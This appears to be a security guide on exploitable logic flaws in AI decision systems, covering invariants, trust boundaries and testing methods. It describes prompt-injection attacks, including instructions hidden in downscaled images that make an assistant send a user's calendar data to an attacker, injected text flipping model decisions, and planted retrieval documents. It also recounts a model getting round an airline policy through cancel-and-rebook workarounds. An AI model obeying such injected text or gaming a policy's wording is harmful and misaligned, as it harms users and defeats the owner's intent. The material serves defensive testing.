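# Exploitable logic flaws in AI decision systems: how attackers use them and how to test for them

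## What a logic flaw in an AI decision system is

An AI decision system is software that uses a model or an algorithm to decide about a person, a payment, a request or a physical action, together with everything that carries out the decision. Most of these decisions are small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical examples: whether an email is spam, which of five tools a software agent should use, and how urgent a support ticket is on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary code gathers the facts, compares the model's score with a threshold (the score at which the system switches from one action to another), applies exceptions, and then files the email, pays the money or opens the door. The decision logic is everything in the system except the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

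An attacker doesn't have to fool the model to get a wrong decision from an AI decision system. A gap in the decision logic may be enough to send money to the wrong person, even when the model works exactly as its makers intended. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide to securing high-risk AI systems, traces most real-world failures to the "glue code" that joins the components. That is a practitioner's judgment and not a measurement, but it explains why testing only the model is not enough.

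### One decision in six stages

Take an online shop that pays refunds automatically, and follow one request through it.

| Stage | Symbol | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | *x* | The customer's message, an order number and a photo of a broken mug |
| Prepared input | *s* | The order record, the photo, and the question "Does the photo show damage?" |
| Model's answer | *r* | Yes, with probability 0.93 |
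| Decision | *d* | Approve, because 0.93 is above the threshold of 0.90 and the customer has had fewer than three refunds this year |
| Action | *a* | The payment service sends $18 to the customer's card |
| Feedback | *h* | The customer's refund count goes up by one |

Five functions connect the stages:

*s* = P(*x*, *h*), *r* = M(*s*), *d* = D(*r*, *s*, *h*), *a* = A(*d*, *s*), *h*′ = U(*h*, *x*, *d*, *a*)

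P prepares the input, M is the model, D is the rule that turns an answer into a decision, and A carries out the decision. U updates the record from *h* to *h*′, and the next request starts from *h*′. Only M contains learned weights. The other four functions, and whatever the system stores in *h*, belong to the decision logic.

The model receives *s*, never *x*, so if P drops the line in which the customer admits to having thrown the mug, no improvement to M will recover it. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a set of small experiments on the code around one commercial model, treats the two parts of the prepared input, the facts and the question, separately. A developer can get the facts right and still ask the model one question while D handles the "yes" as the answer to another. Because *h* returns to the start of the chain, a person can also use an earlier decision to influence a later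 one. For example, a customer who opens a new account for every claim always has a refund count of zero.

### The definition, and a door that unlocks

A logic flaw is a gap or error in the decision logic that lets someone obtain an outcome the system's owner meant to rule out. Suppose the shop's owner wants refunds never to exceed the amount paid. A rule like this, which must hold whatever anyone does, is called an invariant. If a customer clicks twice and A pays twice, the customer gets $36 for an $18 mug, which breaks the invariant. The model's answer is still right, since the photo does show damage.

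Dong and colleagues express the clearest form of this as two conditions. Let C(*s*, *r*) = 1 mean that the response *r* correctly answers *s*, the request the model actually received. Let *d* be the system's decision and *d*\* the decision that the original facts and the owner's policy call for. The system has gone wrong outside the model when C(*s*, *r*) = 1 and *d* ≠ *d*\*. A correct answer can also lead to a wrong outcome one step later, when the decision is right but the action contradicts it.

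A smart-home application called HA-Jev has a simple logic flaw. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it from the project's public code in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, a study of 1,359 vulnerabilities in applications of this type. When a user tells the system to lock the front door, the application sends the request to a model along with a list of predefined actions, each with a short description. The description of "turn_off" includes the words "or lock it", so the model correctly chooses "turn_off" from the list. The code then translates that choice into a general "turn off" command. For locks, however, the code maps turning on to locking and turning off to unlocking, the reverse of the descriptions the model received, so the application unlocks the door.

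The resident triggers the fault without any attack, and whoever is waiting outside benefits from it. The model would pass an accuracy test in this case, because *r* was right for *s*. The fault appears only when someone compares the user's request *x* with the action *a*. Retraining would also be the wrong fix, because a model that returned "turn_on" here would contradict the description it was given.

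### Typed decision models

HA-Jev runs on Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in mid-September 2026. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. A more descriptive name is "typed decision model", because it returns only a choice, a score or a probability for software to act on. Li and colleagues list 27 such models with their release dates, including models from OpenAI (6 October), Microsoft (9 October), Google (11 November) and Snowflake (20 November).

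*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) gives the fullest definition. The application sends a state, either free text or a structured record, and one or more questions. For each question, the developer declares a finite set of permitted answers at the time of the call and can describe them in a rubric. The model returns a probability for each permitted answer, sometimes with a separate confidence figure, and no text. It evaluates each question without access to its answers to the others.

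Three kinds of question are common. In Jev, a yes/no question returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a statement is to be true, a choice question returns probabilities over a list of options, and a score question places the input on a scale whose levels the developer has described (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). OpenAI's service supports the same three. When the programmer Simon Willison sent it a picture of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, the only substantive part of the reply was a probability of 0.0 (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*).

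The application still has to turn that number into a decision. *S1-Evo* (2026) gives the general form: the code picks the most probable option or compares the output with a threshold, and it sends the case for review when the confidence is too low. For a yes/no question with probability *p*, confidence *c* and thresholds τ and τ_c, the function D could read:

- escalate if *c* < τ_c
- approve if *c* ≥ τ_c and *p* ≥ τ
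- refuse if *c* ≥ τ_c and *p* < τ

Escalation means passing an uncertain or risky case to a person or a slower check. For example, the document-storage company Box classifies business documents, automates the routine ones and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In each line of the rule, the developer can choose the wrong comparison, threshold or order.

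Speed and low price make it attractive to use such rules widely. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch post by TypeSafe's founder, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), with no charge for output. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) describes Google's service as evaluating 1,000 questions in one pass. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Srivastava, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of its own model, describes outputs "that software can immediately act on". A mistake in D can therefore repeat many times before a person looks at any case.

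Almeida calls these models "smart if-statements" and argues that reliable systems are easier to build with them because the surrounding code constrains them. This is right about the form of the answer, since a typed model cannot return an option that is not on the list, and the developer no longer has to extract a verdict from prose. But the guarantee covers only the type of the answer, not what happens after it, and "Turn_off" was a valid value. *Poisoned into Action* (2026), a pilot study of attacks on workflows built around typed decisions, also concludes that typed outputs make the interface explicit without ensuring that the action is correct or safe.

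Willison points out that these models return only numbers, so if Jev marks a message as spam, the user cannot learn which part of the message was responsible. A tester therefore has to keep *s*, *r*, *d* and *a* for each case and compare them. Answers can also change between identical calls. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which 4 of 510 labels differed on an exact repeat, which is few, but enough for a test near a threshold to pass on one run and fail on the next.

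### Attacks on the model, and where the line blurs

Much AI security research has focused on attacks on M itself. In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that leads the model to a wrong answer, so that C(*s*, *r*) = 0. *S1-Evo* describes attacks of this type against typed decision models. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, which corrupts the weights before the first request arrives. Theft of weights gives the attacker a copy of the model and need not change any decision. An attacker can exploit a logic flaw without doing any of these things, and developers can repair it by changing code, configuration or policy while leaving the weights unchanged.

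Some flaws involve both the decision logic and the model's weights. The wording of an option is part of the decision logic, because the developer writes it, but sensitivity to that wording comes from the weights. Tang and Zheng report a comparison of two open models on yes/no option names, in which one model's decisions flipped 76.9% of the time and the other's 19.5%. An owner could attribute the flips to the model, for following the label instead of its definition, or to the developer, for choosing a loaded label. Renaming the option is easier to try than changing the model.

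It can also be hard to say whether a flaw lies in the model or in how a developer has divided the work between model and code. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested seventeen fast systems and one reasoning model on choosing an agent's next action, and paired each choice with factual questions about the same situation. Most wrong actions followed a correct reading of the facts. Where the facts provably determined the right action, ordinary code that combined the model's own factual answers corrected the failure. The model made the error in these cases, but the developer arguably made one too by asking it for a conclusion that a simple rule could draw.

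Planted documents are harder to classify. Many systems retrieve documents at the moment of decision and add them to *s*. An outsider who gets a false document into that collection has poisoned the collection rather than the training data, and the model's output may be correct given the evidence it receives. *Poisoned into Action* recorded six executions that violated security after ordinary retrieval had brought in planted material. If P admitted an outsider's document as though it were the owner's record, that is a logic flaw. If the document led the model to a conclusion that the rest of the evidence contradicted, the attack is better called evasion. A logic flaw can also cause poisoning when a system retrains on its own past decisions, because an error in what U records becomes part of the training data.

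A tester can usually tell whether the fault is in the logic by holding the weights fixed and checking whether *r* was a right answer to *s*. If it was, and the owner forbids the outcome, the logic is at fault. If *r* was wrong, the logic may also be at fault for letting one wrong answer cause the outcome. For example, a shop that pays out $10,000 because someone fooled its model into a single "yes" also lacks a payout limit, and adding one is quicker than fixing the model.

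### Why scanners miss these flaws

A vulnerability scanner is a program that automatically checks software for known weaknesses. *Business Logic Vulnerabilities in the Digital Era* (2025), a literature review with seven practitioner interviews, says that tools such as Nessus and OpenVAS report missing patches, insecure configurations and exposed ports. A scanner can detect all of these without any information about what the software is for. Other automatic tools feed a program strange inputs and check whether it crashes. The crash serves as the test oracle, the means by which a test tells a right outcome from a wrong one.

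HA-Jev gives neither kind of signal. The model returned a permitted value, the code translated it without an error, and a smart-home application is supposed to be able to unlock doors. Unlocking this one was wrong only because it went against what the resident wanted.

Security specialists knew this problem as business logic errors long before typed decision models existed. The American non-profit MITRE has had an entry for them, CWE-840, in its catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), since 2011. CWE's *Business Logic Errors* describes them as weaknesses that commonly allow attackers to manipulate an application's business logic. According to the entry, automatic tools struggle to find them because they "typically involve legitimate use of the application's functionality" and produce no clear errors at the code level. Deciding whether a behaviour is a weakness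 takes knowledge of the field and of the owner's business rules.

CWE-840 is a grouping, and MITRE prohibits its use as a label for actual vulnerabilities. An analyst has to identify the specific mistake instead, such as failing to enforce that an action happens only once (CWE-837, which would fit the double refund) or that the steps of a process happen in order (CWE-841). Nobody can therefore learn how common logic flaws are by counting reports labeled CWE-840.

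The 2025 review found no agreed definition of these flaws in the literature, but it identified five recurring types: skipping steps in a workflow, exploiting simultaneous requests, exhausting a service through its own business functions, manipulating parameters, and bypassing access controls. All five can occur in the decision logic of an AI system, whether or not the model is involved. The unlocked door example fits none of them well, because the meaning of an answer was not preserved when it passed from one component to another. This kind of failure has many more chances to occur when a component answers questions posed in ordinary language.

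### Evidence from systems that learn nothing

The chain from *x* to *h* applies even if M is not a learned model. For example, a traffic-signal controller may estimate queues from sensor reports and use a fixed formula to lengthen the green phase. The reports are *x*, the estimated queues are *s*, the formula's result is *r*, the chosen phase is *d*, the change of lights is *a*, and the traffic left over for the next cycle is *h*. If someone reports cars that do not exist, the controller applies the formula correctly but gives the green light to the wrong street.

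Such systems are useful evidence because they have no weights, so when an attack on one succeeds, the cause must lie in what the system accepted as fact, in its rules or in its actions. Researchers can also often calculate the worst case from the formula. These systems have a longer history than Jev and its competitors, which have been in use only since September 2026. Tang and Zheng trace most of the newer systems' components to older classifiers, rerankers (programs that reorder search results) and methods for deferring uncertain cases. The mechanism of a flaw carries over from an older or simpler system, but success rates carry over less easily, because an attacker can work out in advance what a fixed formula will return and has to probe a learned model to find out.

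## Map the system and write down what must always hold

To supply what scanners lack, the tester first maps the decision system to find where an outsider can interfere, then turns the owner's policy into invariants, or rules that must always hold. The tester later uses these invariants as the test oracle, the standard for judging whether the system behaved correctly.

Suppose the refund shop now asks its model for *p*, the probability that a claim is genuine. If *v* is the amount claimed in dollars, the system follows three rules:

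- refuse if *p* < 0.50
- pay automatically if *p* ≥ 0.80 and *v* ≤ 200
- send every other claim to a person

The shop pays a $60 claim with *p* = 0.85 at once, while a $500 claim with the same score waits for a reviewer. Even rules this short leave it unclear whether the owner wanted the system to refuse a $500 claim with *p* = 0.30 before any person sees it. They also don't cover a claim for which the model returns no answer.

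### Inputs, and who can write to them

The map lists every input and who can write to it, every branch, every fallback and every action. The shop's inputs look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Message and photo | The customer | The model's answer |
| Amount claimed | The customer | The $200 limit |
| Price paid | The checkout software, shop staff | The size of the refund |
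| Return status | The carrier, and anyone with access to its tracking system | The check that the goods are on their way back |
| Earlier refunds | The refund system, staff at the shop's tills | The check for repeated claims |
| The numbers 0.50, 0.80 and 200 | Developers, and anyone who can edit the settings | Every branch |

The branches are the three rules. The fallbacks are whatever the code does when the model times out, the photo won't open or the order database is down. The actions include the card payment and the new entry in the refund record. They also include the reviewer's "pay" button and the till in the physical shop, which can refund the same mug without running the model.

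A trust boundary is a point where data an outsider can influence enters a part of the system that relies on it. The customer's message crosses one, and so can the return status, even though it comes from a carrier. The US Department of Justice has charged several people over a service that sold access to a shipping company's tracking platform. According to The Gazette, the indictment says they entered false information there between December 2021 and April 2022, so that retailers refunded items nobody had returned. Prosecutors count nearly 10,000 fraudulent returns in five months and more than $8 million in lost merchandise. A tester who wrote only "the carrier" in the second column would have missed this. Employees belong in that column too. 404 Media reported on the indictment of an alleged refund-fraud group that used insiders at Walmart.

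Microsoft advises teams doing threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how) to study the system as it really runs, not the simplified version in the design documents. For example, a map drawn from the design of Need2know, an application that Li and colleagues describe, would show only the model. In the running system, any setting other than the exact word "jev" silently replaces the model with a fallback, a permissive check for overlapping words.

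Some experimental evidence suggests that drawing the map is worth the effort. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 participants security questions about an application, with and without a diagram of how data moves through it. The diagram raised the correctness of their answers by 41%. The experiment was small and used a single application. In practice, testers must often draw the diagram themselves and may get it wrong.

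*Nudge the Judge* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether outside data reaches the model. The tool starts at each call to the model and traces the data backward to sources outside the application, such as web pages, files and replies from other services. It then puts a unique, harmless marker into each candidate field and runs the application. A field counts as reachable only if its marker appears in what the model receives. Of the 356 most popular open-source Jev projects inspected, 228 (64%) had at least one reachable input that an outsider could control. Controlling such an input does not by itself give an attacker the outcome they want.

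For the refund shop, the tester should also trace backward from every payment. The amount claimed goes straight from the web form to the comparison with $200 and need not pass through the model, so a trace that starts at the model would miss it. A marker also reveals only the paths that run during the test, so a path that opens when the database is down won't show up unless someone takes the database down.

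### Finding the invariants

Testers can start with the owner's written policy, but policies often forbid a method when the owner cares about an outcome. In an example Anthropic described in November 2025, its model Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's customer-service agent under a policy that banned changes to basic economy bookings. In some cases the model cancelled the booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted. In others it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. Every step obeyed the policy, but the customer still got a changed flight. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it aimed to prevent changes by any route, the model stopped using these workarounds.

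The refund shop has the same weakness. The rule "Claims above $200 go to a person" applies to each claim separately, so a customer with a $600 order can file three claims of $200 without any of them going to a person. A language model may act on a sentence about the owner's intent, but ordinary code can't. The invariant therefore has to measure the result, here the total the system has paid automatically for one order.

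Policy text can also change meaning when someone converts it into rules that software can check. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had a language model convert 714 sentences about who may access what into formal rules. The rules matched the sentences in 95.7% of cases and were wrong in 31. A second check translated each rule back into English and asked a model whether the original sentence stated it. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences to human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Checks on form alone do far worse. The structural tests in the team's earlier system caught 9.2% of the errors of meaning that the system planted in correct rules. For example, a well-formed rule may open a patient's whole record when the sentence lets the user see only the patient's medical identifier.

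A condition can also appear in the translated policy but have no effect. The policy language that Habib and colleagues used could not express conditions, so their software exported them as comments, which the enforcing program ignores. They also tested a stricter export that left out every conditional permission, which is safer but denies some access that the policy allows. If the owner leaves a required condition out of the original policy, a faithful translation will lack it too, and "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent" (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

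Abuse cases, which are short accounts of how someone might misuse a working system, can fill some of these gaps. The five types of flaw in *Business Logic Vulnerabilities in the Digital Era* make good prompts. For each step in the map, a tester can ask what happens if a customer skips it or does it twice at the same moment. In 2025, the security organisation OWASP published a longer list, with ten classes of business-logic abuse. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026), a study of cashback schemes, describes these abuses as sequences of valid actions that together break a business rule.

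A Seattle case shows the kind of sequence to look for. According to the US Department of Justice, a clothing retailer paid refunds as soon as a customer scanned a return label at a post office. Five sisters allegedly scanned the labels, kept the goods, and then returned them at the retailer's stores for a second refund, costing the retailer more than $1 million. Someone who knows only the website is unlikely to think of store returns, and the weakness of abuse cases is that they depend on a tester who understands the whole business. AI agents cannot yet be relied on to replace that tester. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the best of six agents found the flaw in only 23.11% of attempts.

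Writing invariants takes less imagination when you start from past losses. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) examines thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. For each of 28 thefts, the researchers wrote an invariant into the program's code and replayed the attack. All 28 attacks failed, but this was guaranteed because the researchers kept only invariants that stopped the attack. For another 25 attacks, they found no such invariant within the eight hours they allowed per case.

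The results for honest users are more useful. The team replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, and 98.3% went through unchanged. This average makes the invariants look better than they are, because two of the contracts supplied 93% of the transactions. In one program, Yearn yDAI, a new rule that let only the program's governors call a certain function would have refused 88 of the 93 earlier calls, all 88 from an honest maintenance bot. Another rule required a price to stay within 10% of a reference value and refused legitimate requests on days of ordinary volatility. By the team's classification, programs whose rule was too strict or whose numeric limit was too tight account for 969 of the 1,526 transactions that changed.

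The shop can copy this method by running last year's claims through each proposed invariant and reading every claim it would have stopped. But past losses become a poorer guide as fraudsters change tactics. According to the indictment in *USA v Kaif et al* (2023), a refund-fraud organisation claimed that goods had never arrived or that the box was empty, and often changed its tactics when retailers changed their refund policies. Unlike an invariant written to block last year's trick, a limit on the total refunded still applies when the tactics change.

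### Five invariants for the refund shop

1. Refunds for an item, through every channel, never total more than the customer paid for it.
2. Automatic refunds for one order never total more than $200.
3. The system never pays automatically without a model answer of at least 0.80 for that claim, with the facts as they stand when the money leaves.
4. A refund never goes to anyone except the customer who paid.
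5. Every claim that the system neither pays nor refuses under its rules gets a decision from a person within five working days.

In symbols, if a customer paid *c* for an item and the shop has refunded *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ for it, the first invariant is *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *c*. A rule of "never refund an item twice" would stop the shop from refunding $5 for a scratch and the rest when the customer returns the item. A limit on the whole order would be too loose, because a customer who bought two $18 mugs could collect $36 for a single broken one.

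The second invariant prevents the attack that uses three $200 claims. The third is stricter than the original rule. If a customer files a $20 claim, gets a score of 0.90 and then changes the amount to $180, the old score no longer counts. This invariant also prevents payment when the model returns nothing. The fifth protects honest customers, because a system that refused every claim would satisfy the other four.

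None of the five invariants would have stopped the alleged tracking fraud, because each refund could match the price paid and go to the person who had paid it. The owner could add a rule that the warehouse must scan the goods before any refund is paid. Honest customers would wait longer for their refunds, and an insider at the warehouse could still enter a false scan. For each invariant, the tester should therefore note which record the check reads and use the map to find who can write to it.

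Software can do part of the search for violations once the rules are written in a form it can read. With *Anota* (2025), developers annotate their code with the intended policy, and a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs, looks for violations. It rediscovered 43 known vulnerabilities and found 22 new ones in popular open-source projects. If there are too many invariants to test at once, Microsoft's guidance suggests starting with those that would do the most harm if broken, even if that seems unlikely, because a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day in a very large system.

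### Where developers have found flaws

Microsoft's guidance, like RAND's, attributes many failures to the connections between components but gives no figures. Li and colleagues give figures for typed decision models. They searched GitHub for applications that use any of 27 listed models, from Jev's release on 15 September 2026 to 26 November, and kept 523 whose source code confirmed that they call such a model. To find vulnerabilities, they checked GitHub's security advisories and searched each project's issue reports for words such as "security" and "vulnerability". MITRE's CVE database, the main public register of vulnerabilities, had no relevant entries yet.

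Li and colleagues kept a report only if it gave evidence of a concrete weakness on a code path connected with the model, and only if the developers had merged or released the affected code. That left 1,359 vulnerabilities, an average of 2.6 per application. They assigned each to the stage that caused it, even when the damage appeared later. Their five stages correspond roughly to the functions P (prepare), M (model), D (decide), A (act) and U (update).

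| Stage | Function | Vulnerabilities | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the judgment | P | 379 (27.9%) | Too little screening of sensitive input (154) |
| Obtaining and validating it | Call to M | 402 (29.6%) | Requests that break limits on credentials or recipients (141) |
| Combining judgments into a decision | D | 121 (8.9%) | Incomplete or inconsistent policy checks (89) |
| Routing and escalation | D | 84 (6.2%) | Carrying on after the model fails (77) |
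| Acting on the decision and reusing it | A, U | 373 (27.4%) | Required decisions omitted or misapplied (84) |

Only 205 of the 1,359 (15%) arose in D, which contains the thresholds and exceptions. A tester who checks just the three refund rules would miss most of what developers have reported.

But many of these vulnerabilities are not logic flaws. The most common causes in the first two stages mainly expose private data or credentials. Sending a customer's address to the wrong company, for example, is serious, but it doesn't make the system approve a refund it should refuse. When Li and colleagues sorted the same cases by what they affect, 538 (39.6%) concerned decision processing and enforcement and 604 (44.4%) concerned data protection and access control. Most of the rest involved crashes, overload and unsafe execution. The 538 cases are the closest to a count of logic flaws, though some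 of the 604 could also lead to a wrong decision, such as when a service fails to check who is calling it.

The study also contains little information about attackers. Its cases are weaknesses that people reported in public code repositories, not attacks in the wild, and the use of these models there was at most about ten weeks old. A bank's private system may fail in other places. A part of the code may also have more reports because more people looked at it. The choice of stage is partly a matter of judgment. Li and colleagues place the HA-Jev fault under acting on the decision, but its developer could also have fixed it by rewriting the description of "turn_off", which belongs to preparation.

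Incomplete policy enforcement is the largest group, with 172 of the 538 cases. In these cases, a rule is missing or some path to an action bypasses it. In the refund shop, the till that pays without checking the refund record would be such a path. Li and colleagues rated 44 of the 172 cases as having a high impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

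## Test what outsiders can put in front of the model

The function P builds the model's input, often from material that outsiders wrote, photographed or recorded. Once the map shows which fields outsiders can write to, the tester checks how the system processes those fields before they reach the model. Capture or conversion may change their contents, and assembly may give an outsider's words more weight than the owner intended.

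### Pictures that change when the system shrinks them

Many image models accept only one size of picture, often 224 by 224 pixels, so P shrinks larger ones first. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can build a picture that looks like one thing at full size and another after shrinking. One such picture looked like a sheep to a person, but Baidu's image service returned "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent, although the researchers could not see how those services resized pictures. A better model would not have helped, because "Grey Wolf" was the correct answer for the small picture the model received.

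Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to pixels that the scaling code skips. The code computes each pixel of the small picture from a window of pixels in the large one. If the picture shrinks by a factor β in each direction and the window is σ pixels wide, the share of original pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one original pixel for each new one, so σ = 1. When it shrinks a picture from 896 to 224 pixels a side, β = 4 and only one original pixel in sixteen affects the result. An attacker can put the hidden picture in those pixels and leave the rest, which dominate what a person sees, unchanged.

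More exactly, the attacker starts with an innocent picture *S* and a hidden target *T*, and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies a condition on the shrunken result:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition means that no pixel of the shrunken picture differs from the target by more than ε. A larger upload increases β and makes the attack easier to hide. In a study by Quiring and colleagues, 36 people failed to spot most of the attack pictures made for two common libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, once β exceeded 5.

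Some scaling methods leave no gaps. Area scaling averages every pixel in the window and widens the window as β grows. The Pillow library also widens its windows for every method except nearest-neighbour, and the participants always spotted the pictures made to attack its bilinear and bicubic methods. However, area scaling can blur details the model needs, and enough of the attack may survive to make the model identify the wrong object, even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted.

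In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits used the same trick to hide written instructions in pictures. In the main demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Shrinking the picture reveals the instructions, and the assistant then sends the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and an AI service called Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so users could not see the version the model received.

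Scaling was only part of the fault in the calendar case. The model followed instructions in text inside a picture, and the connector to outside services approved every action by default without asking the user. A safer scaler would have fixed neither problem, and plainly visible instructions might have worked just as well if the user didn't look closely. Trail of Bits therefore recommends requiring explicit confirmation before any sensitive action triggered by an input. The firm also recommends limiting upload size and not shrinking images at all, rather than relying on the choice of scaling method. A size limit is easier to verify than the safety of a scaler, but a strict one would reject many ordinary phone photos.

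To test for this flaw, a tester can save the exact picture the model receives and compare it with the upload, then shrink the upload again with area scaling. If the two small pictures differ greatly, a few pixels are controlling the result. When an outside provider does the scaling, the tester can't save the small picture but can often work out the scaling method. Trail of Bits sent checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and identified the scaler from the distortions in the output. These tests cover only image scaling. The Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) also lists audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

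### A video in place of the camera

Outsiders can also replace the device that P relies on to capture the input. MITRE's ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, includes a Chinese tax fraud that did this. Lan Tianming's 2021 report in the *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* describes the fraud, based on information from Shanghai prosecutors and a suspect's statements. The group wanted shell companies that could issue false invoices, and registering a company on a government platform required a check of the registrant's face. Members bought portraits and identity details for 30 yuan each and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. They then ran the check on a modified phone, which sent the platform the prepared video without starting its camera.

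The face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the group had bought, so a model that compared the face with that identity would have been right to report a match. Any check for a live person could examine only the video. Lan also describes an attack on the model itself, in which researchers wearing specially made glasses unlocked 19 phone models in 15 minutes. Better training might help against the glasses, but it would help less against the modified phone, because a sufficiently good recording looks the same as a live face.

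*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design in which a phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them, with the trust boundary between the two. The server treats whatever it receives as a record of what was in front of the camera, but the person being verified controls the phone.

A later fact sheet by MITRE (2023) misstates the money involved as "losses of over $77 million". According to Lan, the false invoices totaled more than 500 million yuan, including tax. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts this to $76.2 million and also calls it the value of the invoices. That total isn't the group's income, because people who sell false invoices don't earn the amounts written on them, and it isn't the tax that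 the state lost. Yuan Wei reported in the *Xinmin Evening News* (2021) that the people who defeated the face check faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information.

The method still works on some systems. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a newer ATLAS case from the biometrics company iProov. Its testers fed a face-swapped video through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera, and passed an identity check under a false name in a test environment. iProov has a commercial interest in this threat, but the result is consistent with the earlier crime. SecurityBrief US, covering the same case, reports that face-swap tools can now reproduce head turns and blinks, so asking users to make these movements offers limited protection.

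A tester can repeat the attack on a test copy of the system, using the face of a colleague who has agreed to it. The system should refuse a new recording, a recording it has already received, and a live face swap. The tester also needs to know why it refused each one, because a system that rejected a video only for being blurred may accept a sharper one. Testing with a virtual camera on a laptop isn't enough, because attackers can also use modified phones, which Lan found a seller offering for 1,650 yuan. Security specialists quoted in the article recommend rejecting phone emulators and building a module into phones that prevents software from bypassing the camera. A system that required such a module would also refuse honest people whose phones lack one.

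### Following a marker to the decision

An attacker rarely needs a modified phone to submit text. A stranger can type it into a form, a web page or a review, and the application may copy it into the model's input. The marker test described earlier shows whether this happens. The markers can be random strings such as "qz7-violet-31". When the tester finds one in the model's input, they should note whether it appears under a label such as "customer comment" or among the owner's facts. They should also search the input of later requests, in case the application stores a marker and reuses it.

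A missing marker doesn't prove that a field is harmless. If another model summarises a customer's message first, the summary may drop the random string but keep the customer's argument. A distinctive, harmless statement, such as "the parcel had a violet ribbon", is more likely to survive. The tester finds out whether a field that reaches the model can change a decision by running the application twice from the same starting state, changing only the outsider's text, and comparing the results.

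Luo and colleagues automated both stages in a tool called JevProbe. In 2,273 test cases on 228 open-source applications that use Jev, the application's decision changed 1,853 times (81.5%). In one case, the trading program TradingAgents used Jev to judge whether a piece of financial news was safe to rely on. An inserted instruction lowered Jev's confidence from 0.65 to 0.27, below the program's minimum of 0.5, so the program rejected the news. Jev's answer was still "positive", so a tester who compared only the answers would have missed the effect.

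Luo and colleagues included only Jev applications in which outside text could reach a decision, so the 81.5% is not the share of all Jev applications that an attacker can control. Some of the changed decisions may also have been reasonable given the information the model received. JevProbe's methods include forging approvals, forging test results and removing information, and a careful person might also decide differently after reading a convincing test result. A forged result that changed the decision would still expose a flaw in the application, because it accepted an outsider's claim as evidence.

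Random variation could explain some of the smallest changes. In LiteLLM, another of the applications, a relevance score rose from 0.19 to 0.21, crossing the 0.2 threshold. *Poisoned into Action* found that the probability of the leading option moved by an average of 0.022 between identical calls to the same version of Jev. The two measurements concern different questions, but a tester should repeat both the original and the altered request before attributing such a small shift to the added text.

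Luo and colleagues classified 1,827 of the changed decisions as potentially unsafe:

| Consequence | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information contamination | 1,690 | 92.5% |
| Manipulated validation | 58 | 3.2% |
| Damage to content or data | 57 | 3.1% |
| Access control | 5 | 0.3% |
| Trading and finance | 3 | 0.2% |
| Other | 14 | 0.8% |

"Information contamination" means that the application suppressed relevant information or let untrusted information into later processing. Missing a security alert can be serious, but it is very different from an attacker opening an account or moving money. Only eight cases concerned access control or trading, and all the tests ran in isolated copies without real users or transactions. The study gives strong evidence that outside text can change what these programs do, but much weaker evidence about how much harm would result.

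Seven standard defences did little to stop the attacks. The best one, which encloses outside text in special symbols, reduced the rate of changed decisions from 78.7% to 68.9% on a subset of ten applications. When general-purpose models replaced Jev, average rates were 51% to 67%, though Luo and colleagues had designed the attacks for Jev.

### Planted documents

When an application searches a collection of documents before each decision, an outsider can plant text that doesn't reach the model until a later request. *Poisoned into Action* separates three events that a single success rate would combine: the document enters the collection, its text reaches the model, and the application takes a harmful action. Its experiment ran 20 simulated tasks three times each. Half of the tasks involved releasing documents, and half involved responding to security incidents. The planted text gave a false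 meaning for a code the model had to interpret.

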